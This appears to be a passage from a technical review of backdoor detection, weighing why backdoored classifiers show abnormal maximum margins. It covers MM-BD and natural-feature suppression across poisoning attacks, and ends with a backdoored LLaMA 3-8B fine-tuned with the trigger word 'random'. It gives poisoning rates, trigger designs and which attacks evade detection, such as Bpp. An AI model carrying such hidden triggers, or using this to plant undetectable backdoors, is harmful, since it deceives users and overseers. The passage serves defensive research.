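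Natural features can also behave like triggers. Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on networks that classify point clouds, which are sets of points representing objects in space. The trigger was a small cluster of extra points, meant to resemble something like a ball carried by a pedestrian. The trigger worked on 99% of inputs, but MM-BD flagged only 7 of 10 attacked networks and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean ones. In a similar test on spoken commands, where the trigger replaced 40 of the 8,000 values in a recording, MM-BD classified all 20 networks correctly.

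Wang and colleagues suggest that the point-cloud results are worse because even clean point-cloud networks have the intrinsic backdoors described earlier. If so, the planted trigger has to stand out from natural cues that are almost as strong. This fits the shortcut explanation, but the experiment compares only 10 networks of each kind, and they didn't look for the intrinsic patterns in these networks.

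### How much ordinary class features contribute

To separate the trigger's contribution to the maximum margin from that of natural features, Yang and colleagues extended their linear argument to deep networks. Their method, Class Subspace Orthogonalization, uses about ten clean images per class. For each class t, it learns a mask that picks out the internal features the network needs to recognise those images. It then searches for an input z that maximises

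margin of class t at z − λ × similarity(z, natural features of t)

where the similarity is the average cosine between the internal features of z and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. The weight λ was 400.

Suppressing natural features reduced MM-BD's false alarm rate on clean networks from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs, and from 22% to 12% on a subset of Tiny ImageNet. Strong natural features seem to cause many of these false alarms.

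Yang and colleagues also chose the lowest poisoning rates that still gave a success rate of roughly 90%, which made the backdoors harder to detect. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that use all nine other classes as sources. Each detection figure covers ten networks, all tested five times. The Bpp attack creates its trigger by reducing the number of colour levels and applying dithering.

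| Attack | Share of training set poisoned | Attack success rate | Detected by MM-BD | Detected with natural features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% | 92% |
| Chessboard | 0.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| One brightened pixel | 0.5% | 91.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint 3 × 3 patch | 5% | 96.9% | 98% | 100% |
| WaNet | 5% | 84.5% | 90% | 88% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 91.7% | 76% | 84% |
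| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 5% | 88.5% | 30% | 76% |
| Bpp | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 36% |

Bpp is the clearest exception to the claim that an effective backdoor gives its target class an abnormal maximum margin. The attack succeeded on almost every image, but MM-BD never detected it. The clean-label result is also much weaker than the one in Wang and colleagues' sweep, where the attack had a success rate of 88% and was detected in 8 of 10 networks.

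More poisoning made the abnormality easier to detect. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD's detection rate rose to 66% for Bpp, 78% for the clean-label attack, 88% for the input-aware attack and 98% for WaNet. The inflation explanation predicts this, because repeating the trigger enlarges the response to it even after the attack works reliably.

The patch, chessboard and pixel rows are less useful for judging the effect of repetition. For these four attacks, the success rates and clean accuracies match those in the MM-BD paper to the first decimal place, although the stated poisoning rates differ. The two papers may have used some of the same networks.

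The abnormal margin can persist even when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. MM-BD detected Barni and colleagues' stripes in every trial, but another clean-label attack, Narcissus, in only 16%. Detection also depends on the architecture. In a further BadNets test, MM-BD detected 68% of backdoors in VGG-16 networks but only 42% in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Suppressing natural features raised these figures to 92% and 78%. Many of the backdoors that MM-BD missed had therefore still affected the target class.

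### Does the trigger imitate the target class?

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely images from other classes resembled the natural features of the target class, with and without the trigger. These are average similarities in the last convolutional layer:

| Attack | Other classes, clean | Other classes, triggered | Target class, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
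| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| One brightened pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Faint 3 × 3 patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

For six of the eight attacks, the trigger didn't make images look more like the target class to the network, and if anything made them look slightly less like it. This supports the idea that the network learns a separate feature for the trigger, which can add to the natural features when the search for the maximum margin combines them.

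It is harder to reconcile with Granziol's finding that triggered images lay closer to the mean of the clean target class than genuine target-class images did. The networks, triggers and features all differed. Granziol measured the last hidden layer, where a residual network has usually averaged each feature over the whole image. Two images with features in different places could therefore have similar averages.

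The input-aware and Bpp triggers made images resemble the target class. Such triggers may reuse features the class already has, and would then add less to its maximum margin. MM-BD missed these two attacks more often than the other dirty-label attacks, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

Resemblance to the target class can't be the whole reason for Bpp's low score, though. Yang and colleagues made a trigger from a picture of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class, and blended random pieces of it into the poisoned images. In the strongest version, triggered images had a similarity of 0.64 to the natural features of dogs, compared with 0.67 for real dogs, but the detector with suppression still caught the backdoor in 90% of trials. Bpp's score may also be low because gradient ascent, which starts from random pixels, has trouble finding an input with Bpp's reduced colours.

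We can't tell from these results what share of the target class's margin comes from the trigger, because Yang and colleagues report detections and similarities, not margins.

### Triggers that also appear with correct labels

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which the trigger alone did not determine the label. For example, they added the trigger to frog images and labeled them "bird", but also added it to images from the remaining classes without changing their labels. The network then has to learn to predict "bird" in response to the trigger only when the image shows a frog.

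In the table below, mislabelled images make up a constant 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the number of correctly labelled images with the trigger increases. The detector suppresses natural features.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Attack success rate | Triggered images from the remaining classes sent to the target | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 54% | 96% |
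| 0.05% | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.2% | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 12% | 46% |

The attack success rate on frogs hardly changed, but detections fell by half. The trigger appeared in four times as many images in the last row as in the first, so an abnormal margin requires the pattern to appear consistently with one label, not just often.

The linear classifier used earlier shows how the extra images could have this effect. Suppose a dog image x_d carries the trigger v and keeps the label d, while the target class is t. Fitting it with a margin of at least τ requires

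(w_d − w_t) · (x_d + v) ≥ τ

which rearranges to

(w_t − w_d) · v ≤ (w_d − w_t) · x_d − τ

The trigger's advantage for "bird" over "dog" must therefore be smaller than the clean dog's lead over "bird". For the poisoned frogs, the advantage over "frog" must still be at least 2τ, but the advantage over "dog" now has an upper limit. Since a margin is measured against the highest-scoring other class, this also limits the margin the trigger can produce by itself.

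The shortcut explanation predicts this result, because a trigger that sometimes comes with other labels is a less reliable cue. Early learning could also matter, since a network might take longer to learn a rule that depends on both the trigger and the animal. Yang and colleagues report no loss curves that would test this.

A label-smoothed attack, which Wang and colleagues also tested, weakens the link in another way, because a single trigger can contribute to high confidence without producing it alone. (The attack is unrelated to label smoothing as a regulariser.) The attacker uses several triggers and gives each poisoned image the target label only with some probability, so that the triggers work reliably together but not individually. Suppose each of three triggers adds 4 to the margin for "bird" and a frog's own features subtract 7. One trigger leaves the margin at −3, while all three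 raise it to 5, a two-class confidence of 0.993. MM-BD detected the backdoor at all three poisoning rates tested, though with only one network at each.

### A language model that is less confident on triggered text

The most direct contrary result comes from a language model. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *When Backdoors Speak* that a backdoored LLaMA 3-8B gave its top prediction a lower probability on triggered film reviews than on clean ones. They fine-tuned the model to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 500 clean reviews and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was the word "random" at the end of the review. Accuracy on clean reviews was 97%, and the attack success rate was at least 95%.

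They followed the prediction through the network with a tuned lens, which converts the hidden state h at each layer into a probability for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It first applies a learned correction for that layer,

h′ = Ah + b

and then normalises h′ and passes it through the model's own output layer. For 100 clean and 100 triggered reviews, Ge and colleagues recorded the largest probability at the point where the model was about to give its verdict. In the final layers, it was higher on average for clean reviews.

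The difference was consistent enough that a logistic regression given these largest probabilities from every layer distinguished clean from triggered inputs with 98.8% accuracy. But that accuracy could have come from differences in when the prediction formed as well as in its final confidence.

The same problem affects their main statistical test, which uses a quantity called mean emergence depth. For the last ten layers, it is

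(1/10) Σ i · Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the probability of the predicted label at layer i. The average was much lower for triggered reviews (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰). In a 32-layer model, a label with a probability of 1 in all ten layers scores 27.5, while a label that reaches 1 only in the last three scores 9.3. Both predictions end with complete confidence. A low value can therefore mean that the prediction formed late, which Ge and colleagues also report for triggered reviews.

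The plotted probabilities in the final layers are better evidence of low confidence, but they aren't directly comparable with an image classifier's because the language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. If it gives 0.6 to "positive", 0.001 to "negative" and the rest to words such as "good", its largest probability is only 0.6, but its confidence in "positive" between the two labels alone is 0.998. The fair comparison would use the difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative".

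Training time could also explain part of the contrast. Ge and colleagues trained for about six epochs, so the model saw poisoned reviews about 300 times in total. In Wang and colleagues' BadNets experiments, the model saw 500 poisoned images in each of 60 epochs, for a total of 30,000 presentations. In the one-feature model, a hundredfold increase in presentations adds 4.6 to the margin. The comparison is rough because the learning rates and networks were very different, but the inflation explanation predicts less confidence after such brief training.

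LLaMA also had a different starting point. It had learned the meaning of words like "bleak" from a vast amount of text before it was trained on poisoned reviews, so natural features may have given it large margins on clean reviews from the start. On a negative review, the trigger has to outweigh the evidence from those features. The trigger "Random" is also an ordinary word that occurs in clean reviews, unlike a fixed patch of pixels in the same corner of each image.

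Testing the trigger on a model without a backdoor would help to separate these causes. Ge and colleagues report no such control for the probabilities, but they did include one when they studied written explanations. They asked each model to justify its verdict and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Adding the trigger lowered the clean model's average rating from 3.82 to 3.30 and the backdoored model's from 4.09 to 1.96. The trigger word therefore has a small effect of its own on explanations, which might extend to confidence.

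The tests on other triggers, other datasets and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, mainly covered the quality and consistency of explanations, so the confidence result comes from one model, one dataset and one trigger. It still shows that a trigger can change the prediction almost every time without raising the top probability above its level on clean inputs. Fine-tuning the same model for longer, while tracking the margin between "positive" and "negative", would show whether overconfidence appears with more training.
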